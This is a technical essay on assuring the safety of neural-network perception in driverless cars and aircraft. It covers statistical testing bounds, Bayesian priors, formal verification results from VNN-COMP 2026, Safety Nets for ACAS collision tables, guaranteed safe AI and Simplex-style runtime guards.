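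A result by Littlewood and Strigini shows how little a clean record predicts by itself. If every failure rate seems equally plausible before the test, the probability that a system which has run for t hours without failure will run for another s hours is

t / (t + s).

After n failure-free hours, a system has an even chance of running for another n hours without failure. For a 95 per cent chance of no failure in the next 1,000 hours, it must first complete 19,000 failure-free hours.

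### Adding prior confidence

An assessor who has good reasons to trust a system before the test can claim more from the same number of test hours. Bayesian inference represents this trust as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. When there are few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone can justify a complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires only a partial belief, such as 90 per cent confidence that the rate is below a certain figure. Of all the priors that agree with this belief, it uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

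Bloomfield and Rushby describe the benefit for conventional software. If rigorous development makes an assessor 95 per cent confident that a program has no faults, n clean hours support a claim about the next 10n. The calculation is short. Let θ be the confidence that there are no faults, and x the probability that a faulty program would have survived the n hours. The probability of surviving 10n more is

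(θ + (1 − θ)x¹¹) / (θ + (1 − θ)x).

With θ at 0.95, this is at least 96 per cent for any x. Without the prior, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives 9 per cent. Most of the gain comes from the prior, which guarantees 95 per cent before any testing.

"Bootstrapping" uses this multiplier repeatedly. An aircraft system may need assurance for 10⁹ hours over the life of the fleet, but only a few copies fly in the first year, perhaps for 10⁵ hours in total. A test of 10⁴ hours can support that year. If the year passes without failure, its 10⁵ hours support the next 10⁶, and so on until the fleet reaches 10⁹.

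Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of driverless cars, objects to bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience, though he accepts it where there is justified prior confidence. He adds that it exposes early users to more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree but consider this ethical if the initial risk is already tolerable. Without justified prior confidence, the fleet would have no such protection, and each tenfold expansion would have only about a one in eleven chance of passing without failure.

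### Why a neural network lacks the prior

Nobody can have that kind of confidence in a perception network, because it is bound to make some mistakes. If θ is zero in the formula above, the guaranteed probability of surviving is also zero, because the worst case is a system with a high failure rate that has avoided failure so far by chance.

Zhao and his co-authors therefore use a weaker belief for driverless cars. The assessor has confidence θ that the death rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and wants to be 95 per cent sure that it is below a larger figure p. Without any deaths, their result reduces to

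n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε) miles.

In their example, p is the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, and ε is a hundred times lower.

| Confidence before the test that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Death-free miles to show parity |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 476 million |
| 50 per cent | 273 million |
| 90 per cent | 69 million |
| 95 per cent | None |

A strong prior reduces the required distance to a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, while a weak one increases it. But the strong prior requires 90 per cent confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers before it has driven anywhere, which few people could justify. No number of failure-free miles can support a claim that the failure rate is below ε, the rate assumed in the prior.

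A single death can also undermine a strong prior. For an assessor who starts with 90 per cent confidence, the same method shows that one death raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The assessor allows that a good car might almost never kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that this car is not good.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) proposes basing the prior on safety subsystems that do not use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. On a crowded street, though, such a subsystem would first have to detect pedestrians, which usually relies on machine learning.

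In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a second team led by Zhao, including Banks, tried to find a prior for the network itself. They divide a network's error into three parts: error that is unavoidable because the images are ambiguous, error that arises because even the best network of the chosen design is imperfect, and error that arises because training did not find that best network. They hope that good development can justify some confidence that the last two parts are zero, just as it can justify some confidence that a conventional program is perfect. Even then, the error from ambiguous images would remain. If one encounter in a million were undecidable from the camera image and the car guessed wrong in half of those encounters, the error would be 5 × 10⁻⁷, more than a hundred times the target.

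Zhao et al. also show how mathematical proofs might supply a prior. A verification tool proves that the network's answer stays the same within a small region around each known example. If these regions cover all but a fraction ε of the inputs the network will receive, and the answer is correct throughout each region, the error rate is at most ε. The assessor then chooses θ to reflect doubts about the tool and the assumptions. Zhao et al. call it an open challenge to set θ rigorously or to link other development work to the error rate.

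Dong and colleagues developed this idea into a working method. On an artificial problem with two inputs, they divided the input space into 62,500 cells, estimated the error rate in each, and weighted it by how often inputs would fall in that cell. They estimated an overall error rate of about 0.005, more than a million times the pedestrian target. The problem was only a demonstration, but the method becomes harder to apply as the number of inputs grows. At the same resolution, ten inputs would require about 10²⁴ cells, and a camera image has millions of inputs.

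For images, they therefore compressed each picture to between 8 and 16 numbers and tested a sample of regions. Where a region contains no labelled example, the method takes the network's majority answer as correct. They recognise that this fails where the network is mostly wrong, and a type of pedestrian missing from the data is such a case.

### Whether the test resembles real use

All these calculations assume that the test is a random sample of real use, that someone notices every failure, that the system does not change, and that the failure rate stays constant. Bloomfield and Rushby consider these conditions very demanding even for a claim of 10⁻³.

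Ladkin and Littlewood insist that inputs in future use must have exactly the same distribution as the test inputs, not merely a similar one. Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. Years of logs from normal use would contain no failures, but a new customer whose equipment occasionally produced that combination would see the software fail.

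Small differences between the mix of conditions in testing and in use can also distort a result. Suppose a detector dangerously misses one person in 100,000 at night and one in ten million by day. If 1 per cent of the test encounters are at night, the measured rate will be about 2 × 10⁻⁷. If 10 per cent of encounters in use are at night, the true rate is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, more than five times higher. Developers can correct for night and day because they know that the difference matters, but they cannot correct for conditions they have not thought of. In one case Ladkin and Littlewood describe, the developers were sure that their software did not depend on satellite positioning. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

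Reviewers can easily notice every death, but it is hard to notice every pedestrian the network fails to detect. If reviewers catch only half of the dangerous misses, n encounters with no observed failures support an upper bound of 6/n on the failure rate instead of 3/n. The error is worse if developers use another neural network to check the recordings, because both networks may miss the same people and leave no failure in the log.

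Interventions make the judgement even harder, because if a safety monitor brakes and no accident follows, nobody can observe what would have happened without the braking. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how analysts can reconstruct the missing outcome by simulation, though the result then depends on the simulator.

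Salako and Muhammad also examine logs that record a monitor's failure but not whether it was a false alarm or a missed danger. In one example, the monitor makes about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions and then fails once. An assessor who takes the two types of failure into account may need about 10¹³ further correct decisions to recover the lost confidence, a thousand times as many as an assessor who does not distinguish them. With weaker prior knowledge, no number of further correct decisions is enough. The assessor then cannot rule out that a good monitor never makes that type of error, so one occurrence counts as overwhelming evidence of a bad monitor.

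### Changing software and changing conditions

Littlewood advises treating a program as new after every correction, because nobody can be sure the correction did not introduce a worse fault. For a driverless car, this greatly reduces the evidence available for each version. If the fleet of 3,000 cars receives new software every month, each version drives only 12.5 million miles. Even if no deaths occur in those miles, they support only an upper limit of 24 deaths per 100 million miles, about twenty times the human rate.

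Developers would prefer to carry over the evidence from earlier versions. In the example by Zhao, Salako and their co-authors, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is just enough to show parity. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99 per cent confident, it needs 19 million miles, and at 80 per cent it needs about 170 million. This is more than the original 69 million because the assessor had a strong belief about the old version's safety, but believes only that the new one is probably no worse.

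Moving a car to a different city or climate causes the same problem. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a car has completed 200 clean scenarios in its new conditions. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old conditions raises the assessor's confidence only from 0.844 to about 0.899.

Conditions also persist from one mile to the next, so the miles are not independent. A fleet may drive through months of fine weather and then meet a snowstorm in which many cars fail. Salako and Muhammad modelled an assessor who has some doubt about independence. The assessor's confidence in the system rises at first as failure-free runs accumulate, but eventually falls towards zero, because an unreliable system would produce the same record during a long stretch of easy conditions.

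*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) concludes that, for driverless cars in the same situation, seeing some failures can let confidence grow towards certainty, presumably because failures show that the test included difficult conditions.

### Rare disasters

The 3/λ rule is based on the number of accidents, so it can be badly misleading if a few accidents cause most of the deaths (a heavy-tailed distribution). Suppose a fault makes a car force a coach off a bridge once every billion miles on average, killing 50 people. This adds 5 deaths per 100 million miles, four times the human rate, but a test of 240 million miles has a 79 per cent chance of including no such accident.

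This matters less for a single car than for an aircraft, because car crashes seldom kill many people. It matters more for a fleet, because every car runs the same network, so a faulty update or a new kind of road sign could cause many crashes on the same day. Adding up the miles driven by thousands of cars treats each car as a separate trial, but for such a fault the whole fleet is closer to a single trial.

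### Simulation

Simulation can supply far more test miles than road driving. Zhao, Salako and their co-authors report that by 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, about 500 times the distance it had driven on public roads. If simulated miles counted as much as road miles and included no deaths, they would show that the car was about forty times safer than human drivers.

Simulated encounters cannot count fully as real ones, because the simulator can also be wrong. Suppose that in one encounter in a million, the real car would miss a pedestrian whom the simulated car detects, perhaps because the simulator does not reproduce glare on a wet road. The real miss rate is then at least 10⁻⁶, however many simulated encounters go well. To show that such disagreements occur less than once in a billion encounters, the developer would have to compare about 3 billion real encounters with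 their simulated versions, which is more real driving than the simulation was meant to replace.

Developers can use simulators to concentrate on dangerous scenarios instead of repeating ordinary driving. They estimate how often the car fails in each scenario, multiply this by how often the scenario occurs in traffic, and add up the results. This saves a lot of computing when the scenarios are known. But the frequencies must still come from real roads, and the total leaves out failures in any scenario that nobody has included.

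Dong and colleagues accept simulation as evidence if its fidelity is justifiable, it covers enough scenarios and some real testing confirms it. Under those conditions, simulation is a good way to find faults and can strengthen an assessor's prior. It does not support a claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁹ unless someone can justify the simulator's accuracy to that level.

### Generalisation bounds

Learning theory offers another approach, which is to calculate how well a network will do on new images from how well it did on its training images. For a single network chosen in advance, the calculation is the same as the 3/λ rule. But training selects a network because it does well on those images, so the calculation has to allow for every network that training could have selected. If there are N of them, a network that gets all n training images right has, with 95 per cent confidence, an error rate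 of at most

(ln N + 3) / n.

A detector with ten million 16-bit weights has N = 2^160,000,000 possible settings, so ln N is about 1.1 × 10⁸. With a million training images, the upper limit on the error rate is about 110. No error rate can exceed 1, so this limit gives no information about the detector's error rate.

Newer methods count only the information needed to describe the trained network. If developers could compress the detector to 10 kilobytes without making it worse, the limit would fall to about 5.5 per cent. Related methods, called PAC-Bayes bounds, consider a range of similar networks rather than one. In 2022 Lotfi and colleagues combined the two ideas and obtained some of the tightest published limits, about 1.4 per cent for images of handwritten digits and 17 per cent for a standard collection of small photographs.

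These results help explain why large networks work at all on new images, but they are millions of times too loose for the pedestrian detector. Even if N were 1, the formula would give 3/n, which is what the developer would get from a separate set of n test images. All these bounds also assume that the new images come from the same distribution as the old ones.

### The rate that testing can support

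The table applies the 3/λ rule to the pedestrian detector, assuming ten encounters an hour, no dangerous misses and perfect record-keeping.

| Test of one unchanged version | Clean encounters | Supported rate per encounter | Shortfall against 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded test set | 10,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 100,000 times |
| 100 cars, eight hours a day for a month | 240,000 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 4,000 times |
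| 3,000-car fleet for a month | 4.2 million | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 240 times |
| 3,000-car fleet for a year | 50 million | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 20 times |

A real test would support a weaker claim than this, because it would not meet all the assumptions. Before release, a careful developer could credibly claim about 10⁻⁴ dangerous misses per encounter, or perhaps 10⁻⁵ with great effort. Such a claim requires a fixed version, a random sample of encounters from the intended city, and people who check the recordings independently of the network. A developer with a large fleet might be able to claim 10⁻⁶ if it kept the same version for months and found nearly all of the fleet's misses.

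The nuclear industry's experience with conventional software suggests that even these figures may be too optimistic. The software of Sizewell B's main protection system originally had to meet a limit of 10⁻⁴ failures per demand. According to Littlewood, experts agreed that the quality of its development, extensive tests and a very large analysis of its code together supported only 10⁻³.

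## Proving that a neural network behaves as required

Testing before release can support a claim of about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ dangerous misses per encounter, partly because each test covers only one input. A formal proof can cover infinitely many inputs by showing that for every input x in a defined set X, the network's output f(x) lies in a defined set Y.

A program called a verifier usually searches for a counterexample, an input in X whose output falls outside Y. If it finds one, the developer has a specific input on which the network fails. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property, and no further test inside X can fail.

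### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂

ReLU is a common non-linear function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The developer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest method computes an interval for each value in the network. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ does too. Subtracting 1 from the sum gives a number between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. The largest possible y therefore seems to be 2 − 0 = 2, which is above the limit, so the proof fails.

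The requirement still holds, because the true maximum of y is 1. The unit h₁ reaches 2 only when both inputs are 1, and h₂ is then 1 rather than 0. Interval arithmetic gives a higher bound because it combines the worst value of each unit, even though the two cannot occur together.

One remedy is to divide each input's range into quarters. With two inputs, this gives 16 boxes, and interval arithmetic proves y ≤ 1.5 in every one. But an image with 1,000 pixels would need 4¹⁰⁰⁰ boxes, or about 10⁶⁰².

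The developer can also split the proof into cases by whether each unit is on or off. The input to h₁'s ReLU is never negative, so only h₂ needs two cases. If h₂ is off, x₁ + x₂ is at most 1, and y = x₁ + x₂. If h₂ is on, y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 1. Both cases satisfy the requirement.

A third method uses straight lines as bounds instead of checking each case. For all inputs, h₂ is at least x₁ + x₂ − 1, so y is at most 1. This bound on y is exact here, but in a deep network such bounds are usually loose too.

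### What each method guarantees

Exact search extends the argument about on and off units to the whole network. Once the verifier fixes every unit as on or off, the network is a linear formula that standard algorithms can check. Given enough time, the search always ends in a proof or a counterexample. But k undecided units have up to 2ᵏ combinations of states, or about a million for 20 units. Good solvers rule out most combinations without examining them, though the general problem is NP-complete and no known method is fast on every network.

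Bound propagation carries straight-line bounds from layer to layer. It is much faster, and a correct implementation never proves anything false, but it may end without an answer because the bounds loosen as they pass through the layers. The leading tools then branch: they split an undecided unit into its on and off cases, compute tighter bounds for each, and repeat until the bounds are tight enough to give an answer. With branching, the method can also give a definite answer for any ReLU network, given enough time.

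Larger networks are harder to verify because they have more units that may be undecided and more layers in which bounds loosen. The size of the input set X matters just as much. If X contains only slightly altered versions of one photograph, most units stay on or stay off across all of X, and a verifier can sometimes handle a very large network.

Randomised smoothing gives a different kind of guarantee and hardly depends on the network's size. The developer adds random noise to an image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes the most frequent answer. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the leading answer has a probability of at least p (more than one half), that answer cannot change under any alteration smaller than

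R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.58. A change of that size, spread evenly over an image with 150,528 values, alters each value by less than half of one of the usual 255 brightness steps. The guarantee also applies only to the voting version of the network, so a car would have to run its detector many times on every frame. And because the developer estimates p from samples, each guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, commonly 99.9 per cent, which leaves a one in a thousand chance that it is wrong, far above a target of 3 × 10⁻⁹.

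### ACAS Xu and the 2026 competition

The experimental ACAS Xu networks became the standard test for verifiers because they are small and their five inputs have physical meanings, which lets engineers write requirements such as "if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards us, do not advise that there is no conflict". In 2017 researchers published Reluplex, a solver designed for neural networks, and used it to check ten such requirements. The checks took between seconds and days, and some did not finish.

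Verifiers now compete every year on these networks and many others. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the 116-second limit for each, many in about two seconds. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

The network gives new advice as the encounter develops, so a counterexample here does not necessarily mean a collision. To prove that the aircraft will stay apart, engineers need more than a proof about one piece of advice. They have to combine the network with a model of how aircraft move, as Julian and Kochenderfer did for a simplified version of the system.

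The competition's winning tool, α,β-CROWN, uses bound propagation with branching and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94 per cent) in the 24 main benchmarks. A deliberately simple entry that searched for counterexamples and then propagated bounds without branching solved 46 per cent. The table shows the winner's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
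|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (13,000 parameters) | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier (138 million) | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image classifiers for 100 classes (2.5 to 3.8 million) | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers (about 70,000) | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classifiers trained to be easier to verify | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic sign classifiers (0.9 to 1.8 million) | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Reduced YOLO object detector (52 × 52-pixel images) | 66 | 0 | 6 |

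The outcome depends on more than the network's size. The winner solved every problem for the largest network, which has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, although some of those problems allowed changes to only a single pixel. The transformers contain functions that are more complicated than ReLU and harder to bound.

The traffic sign results are the most worrying for driving. No tool proved any property, and the winning tool found a small change to the image that altered the network's answer in 36 of the 45 problems. The object detector did much better. The property tested was that at least one box keeps identifying the same object with sufficient confidence, which is close to what a pedestrian detector needs. But the detector's designers simplified the network and trained it to resist small image changes, and a high-definition camera image has more than 700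 times as many pixels as the detector's input.

The organisers of each benchmark choose the images, the permitted changes and the time limit, and some leave out images that are too easy. These percentages therefore don't estimate how often a proof would succeed on the road.

Classifiers trained to be easier to verify give a better indication. On a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, one of them labelled 83.5 per cent of the test images correctly. For 66 per cent of the images, α,β-CROWN could also prove that the label would stay correct under any change of up to 2/255 in each pixel value. The corresponding figures for a similar network trained for changes of up to 8/255 were 57 and 35 per cent. Even in the better case, about a third of the images had no proof, whereas the pedestrian target allows one dangerous miss in 300 million encounters.

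### Errors in the verifier

An assessor also has to trust the verifier. The competition organisers marked at least one result as incorrect for eight of the 13 tools, including one for the winner. Some of these were invalid counterexamples rather than false proofs. Many verifiers also model the network with exact arithmetic, while the processor that runs it rounds numbers, so the verifier's result can be wrong when the network only barely satisfies or violates the property.

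The competition can miss false proofs because it accepts a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. One entry, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 properties of the vision transformers, while the winner proved only 123. ACT may have a better method for transformers, but the creators of this benchmark removed the images with known counterexamples and warn that the benchmark may not expose faulty verifiers.

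Verifiers could instead write out each proof for a separate, simpler program to check. These proofs can be very long, but the best algorithm in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2026) shortens them by 37 to 82 per cent, while making verification 7 to 20 per cent slower. The competition's organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

### Checking every input

For some functions, engineers can check every input instead of using general proof methods. At the German Aerospace Center, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues did this for two simplified, open-source collision avoidance systems in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026). HCAS advises turns, and VCAS advises climbs and descents.

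The full ACAS X systems get their advice from precomputed tables, which take up hundreds of gigabytes in raw form. Even when reduced by a factor of about 180, the horizontal table exceeds two gigabytes, while a current flight management computer may have 512 megabytes of memory. The networks that compress these tables introduce errors, which a Safety Net stores separately and corrects.

The researchers first divided each system into smaller networks. HCAS has 40 networks, one for each combination of eight values of time to closest approach and five previous advisories. Each network takes the distance, bearing and relative heading of the other aircraft, which gives 32 × 41 × 41 = 53,792 possible inputs. VCAS has nine networks, each with 4,053,465 possible inputs.

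They trained each network on its entire table and tested it on the same data. This is acceptable here because there are no new inputs, so the network only has to memorise a known function. In most machine learning it would be a serious mistake, because it would not show how the network handles inputs it has not seen.

After training, they ran each network on every input in its table and compared the network's advice with the table's. They stored each input for which the two differed, along with the table's advice, in a list of exceptions. In flight, the system checks this list first and runs the network only if the current input is not on it. The combined system therefore gives the table's advice for every input in the table.

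| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Exceptions per network, on average | about 190 | about 90,000 |
| Total size | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |
| Time per answer on an ordinary processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

Both systems fit into existing avionics memory and run far faster than the required one answer per second. The networks themselves are not very reliable. The VCAS network alone would give the wrong advice for more than 2% of inputs, far more than safety engineers could accept. But a worse network would only make the list of exceptions longer, so training quality affects the system's size, not its correctness.

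An exhaustive check shows that a Safety Net agrees with its table at every listed input. This is much stronger evidence than EASA's learning assurance normally produces, because generalisation bounds for large networks are usually too loose to be useful. Christensen and colleagues argue that the check also meets the objectives for verifying the trained model against its requirements. EASA's current limit of DAL C still applies, however strong the evidence is.

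The guarantee covers only the listed positions. Real aircraft also fly between them, so the system rounds each measurement to the nearest listed value. The 41 listed bearings, for example, are nine degrees apart. Someone still has to show that advice for the rounded position is safe at the real one. An earlier Safety Net from 2021 proved agreement over continuous regions instead of single points, but only for fixed aircraft speeds and one time to closest approach.

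The two systems are also smaller than the real ones. A comparable table for ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion entries per network. Checking one network's entries at 20 microseconds each would take less than seven hours, so running time is not the main difficulty. The list of exceptions, however, could become much longer. If the original table gives bad advice, the Safety Net will also reproduce it.

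### Why this does not work for camera images

A Safety Net needs a list of all inputs and the right answer for each. Camera images have neither.

Even a ten-pixel greyscale image with 256 brightness levels per pixel has about 10²⁴ possible versions. Checking them all at 20 microseconds each would take about 770 billion years. Better methods can reduce this problem of scale because a proof does not have to examine inputs one by one.

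The other obstacle is specification. Even with a verifier that could instantly answer any question about any network, the developer would still have to define the set of images that contain a pedestrian, and nobody can. A rule or program that sorted all images correctly would already be a perfect pedestrian detector. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop organised by Rajeev Alur, identifies both obstacles, finding that formal verification scales badly and often cannot deal with semantic properties, which depend on what an input represents.

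Researchers therefore usually prove local robustness, a property they can define, which means that small pixel changes do not alter the network's answer. This does not show that the answer is right. For example, a network that always answers "no pedestrian" is perfectly robust. Similarly, if a detector misses a woman in a dark coat, a verifier may prove that it also misses her in every nearly identical image.

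Such proofs also cover very few of the images a camera would record on a street, because each applies only to images almost identical to one photograph. The next photograph of the same person is usually far outside that set. The workshop's participants observed that research on attacks often considers only small pixel differences, whereas real images change because of rain, fog or people altering the scene.

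Local robustness can even be the wrong requirement. At night, a distant person in dark clothes may differ from the background by only a few brightness steps. A proof that covers changes of up to eight steps might then cover an image without the person. The detector would have to give the same answer for both images, so it would be wrong about one of them.

Some benchmarks use more realistic changes. In MetaRoom, the verifier covers every pixel value that a slight camera movement could produce. The winner solved 99 of MetaRoom's 100 problems, but the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 30 mph travels in less than a microsecond.

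Another benchmark attaches an image generator to the network. The generator takes the distance to a vehicle and four numbers describing the surroundings and produces a picture, from which the network estimates the distance. The verifier then has to consider five inputs instead of thousands of pixels, and it can compare the estimate with the distance given to the generator. The two best tools solved 20 of the 21 problems. Using a generator is probably the most promising way around the lack of a specification, but the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce. If the generator never produces wet roads at dusk, the proof does not cover them, and nobody has a way of showing that a generator covers a real street well enough to support a claim of 10⁻⁹.

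### Cheaper proofs

During 2026, AI models made machine-checked proofs about ordinary software much easier to produce. An engineer writes a specification, a model writes the program and the proof, and a small conventional program checks every step of the proof. Nobody has to trust the model, because the checker rejects a faulty proof. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the physicist Max Tegmark gave success rates of 27 per cent with the proof language Lean, 44 per cent with Rust and 82 per cent with Dafny, and predicted that they would soon rise.

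AI also helps with the problem of scale. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build a verifier called Vibecheck in two months. It came second in the 2026 competition, 56 problems behind the winner, and the organisers marked none of its main results as incorrect. Such AI-written tools may well extend proofs to larger networks and images, but they cannot change the fact that each undecided unit may double the number of cases.

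Making proofs easier to produce does little to solve the problem of specification. A checker can confirm that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification describes pedestrians. When proofs took a lot of work, engineers could regard that work as the main difficulty, but as it decreases, the missing specification matters more.

Easily produced proofs are still valuable for the rest of the car, because engineers can specify the braking software, the libraries that carry out the network's arithmetic and the program that converts the network for the car's processor. If proofs made the risk from everything except perception negligible, perception could account for all the permitted pedestrian deaths instead of half. Its target would rise from 3 × 10⁻⁹ to 6 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous misses per encounter, still more than ten thousand times stricter than the 10⁻⁴ that testing can credibly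 support.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Max Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a broader use of proofs, which they called "guaranteed safe AI". In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be probabilistic, such as an upper limit on the chance of a collision.

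For a driverless car, the world model would have to describe how people and vehicles move and how they appear to the cameras. The specification might set a maximum number of collisions per hour. The approach is attractive because it would prove the kind of claim a safety case needs, instead of a substitute such as local robustness.

Bloomfield and Rushby call the proposal speculative because they do not think anyone can yet understand learned components well enough to keep faults out of them. They also point out that many disasters happen while every component works as specified, because the designers considered too small a part of the system's surroundings. A world model could also leave out relevant parts of the surroundings, and a proof based on it would not reveal the omission.

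Supporters can reply that nobody needs to understand how the network works. A verifier can prove facts about millions of weights that no person could interpret, or check each action the network proposes before the car carries it out. Supporters can also reply that a world model need not be exact. It can allow for uncertainty by including every way a pedestrian might plausibly move, and engineers can test it against observations. Its assumptions are at least written down, so others can criticise them.

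Tegmark argues that people need not deploy the neural network itself. A powerful network could discover a good method, and AI could then turn that method into ordinary software with a proof. If this worked for perception, reviewers would again have readable code. But nobody has yet extracted a conventional program from a network that recognises pedestrians as well as the network does, and proving such a program correct would still require a specification.

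These replies are persuasive for functions like airborne collision avoidance, where a few numbers describe the situation and physics limits what can happen next. They are much weaker for a city street. A model that includes every plausible pedestrian movement may leave the car unable to move, and the model would also have to predict camera images in all kinds of weather and light. As with simulation, even a flawless proof could support a claim only as strict as the evidence for the model's accuracy allows.

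## Guarding the network and adding redundancy

Neither testing nor proof comes close to showing that a pedestrian detector makes fewer than 3 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous misses per encounter. Engineers can instead rely on the detector less, either by putting an assured guard around the unassured network or by adding perception channels in the hope that one will detect people another misses.

Guarding a network is easier than proving it safe, because a guard only has to check the vehicle's current situation rather than every situation the network might meet. But engineers have to define danger in terms a simple program can evaluate, and they need sensors that take the measurements the program uses.

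### The Simplex design

Many guards follow a pattern called Simplex, which engineers first used to try out new controllers on critical equipment. One cycle works as follows.

1. The main controller, which may be a neural network, proposes a command.
2. A monitor measures the state of the vehicle and checks whether it is safe to continue.
3. If it is, a switch passes the network's command to the motors and brakes.
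4. If it is not, the switch disconnects the network and connects a simple fallback controller, which usually slows the vehicle down or stops it.
5. When the vehicle is clear of danger, the monitor gives control back to the network.

The monitor has to act while the fallback can still succeed. Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 m/s and the fallback brakes at 6 m/s². The car needs 20² / (2 × 6), or 33 metres, to stop. If the monitor triggers the fallback only when the wall is 30 metres away, the car will crash even if the fallback works perfectly. Engineers also set a wider margin for returning control to the network than for taking it away, because rapid switching between two controllers can make a vehicle unstable.

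Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system for a small rover that drives along a corridor. The network and the guard run on the same chip, but separation software prevents a crash or cyberattack on the network's side from reaching the guard. The guard uses only lidar, which measures distance directly and needs no learned component to interpret its readings. It discards every lidar point above the height of the rover and reduces the rest to the distances ahead, to the left and to the right. As an obstacle gets closer, the guard limits the rover's speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stops it.

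When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the guard ordered a stop within one 0.1-second cycle. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover began to weave, but the guard slowed it near the walls and it finished the course without a collision.

One design choice shows how hard this would be on a street. The corridor was only about two metres wide, so generous safety zones at the sides would have caused many needless stops. The researchers made the side zones smaller, partly because the network never commands more than 1 m/s in normal use. The protection at the sides therefore depends to some extent on the network whose errors the guard is supposed to make harmless. Generous side zones would cause needless stops for cars too, because cars constantly pass within a metre or two of people who are in no danger.

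### Where a guard works well

The unmanned aircraft that has to stay inside a fixed block of airspace is a much better case for a guard. At 20 m/s, if the fallback turns the aircraft back with a 30-degree bank, the turn has a radius of about 71 metres. If the navigation system may be wrong by 10 metres and the guard takes a second to act, the guard has to take over about 100 metres before the boundary. This calculation doesn't depend on what the network has learned or what its camera shows.

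The safety case also doesn't require the network to be very reliable. A perfect guard never fails, even when the network does, so engineers can multiply the rate at which the network would leave the airspace by the probability that the guard is imperfect, without assuming that the two fail independently. Suppose the network would leave the airspace once in 100 hours, a rate testers can support with about 300 failure-free hours. Suppose also that the guard has a 10⁻⁴ probability of imperfection, Rushby's rough estimate for software at aviation's strictest level. Faults in the guard's software would then let the aircraft leave the airspace at most once in a million hours. Engineers would add the risk of hardware failures separately.

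Bloomfield and Rushby call a system "assuredly guarded" if its guards use no machine learning for either perception or action. They note that F3269-17, an industry guideline for unmanned aircraft, endorses the approach.

### Guards that check a car's actions

A guard for a car could check whether each planned manoeuvre keeps a safe distance. In 2017 engineers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of rules for this called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). For a stationary obstacle, the safe distance is

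d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)² / (2b),

where v is the car's speed, ρ its response time, a the most it might accelerate during that time, and b how hard it will then brake. With a speed of 50 km/h, a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 3 m/s² and braking of 4 m/s², the distance is 37 metres.

Suppose a pedestrian is standing 30 metres ahead. If perception has put the pedestrian in the local model, the guard brakes because 30 is less than 37. If perception has missed the pedestrian, the nearest object in the model might be a parked van 80 metres away, and the guard lets the car accelerate because 80 is more than 37. The guard's formula is right and its software may be flawless, but it uses the same faulty model as the planner it is checking.

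Bloomfield and Rushby make this criticism of RSS and of NVIDIA's similar Safety Force Field. It applies equally to REDriver, which checks planned paths against Chinese traffic law. Such guards are still worth having because they catch planning errors, but they do not help with perception errors. The worked example gave half of the pedestrian budget to perception, and planning errors fall in the other half.

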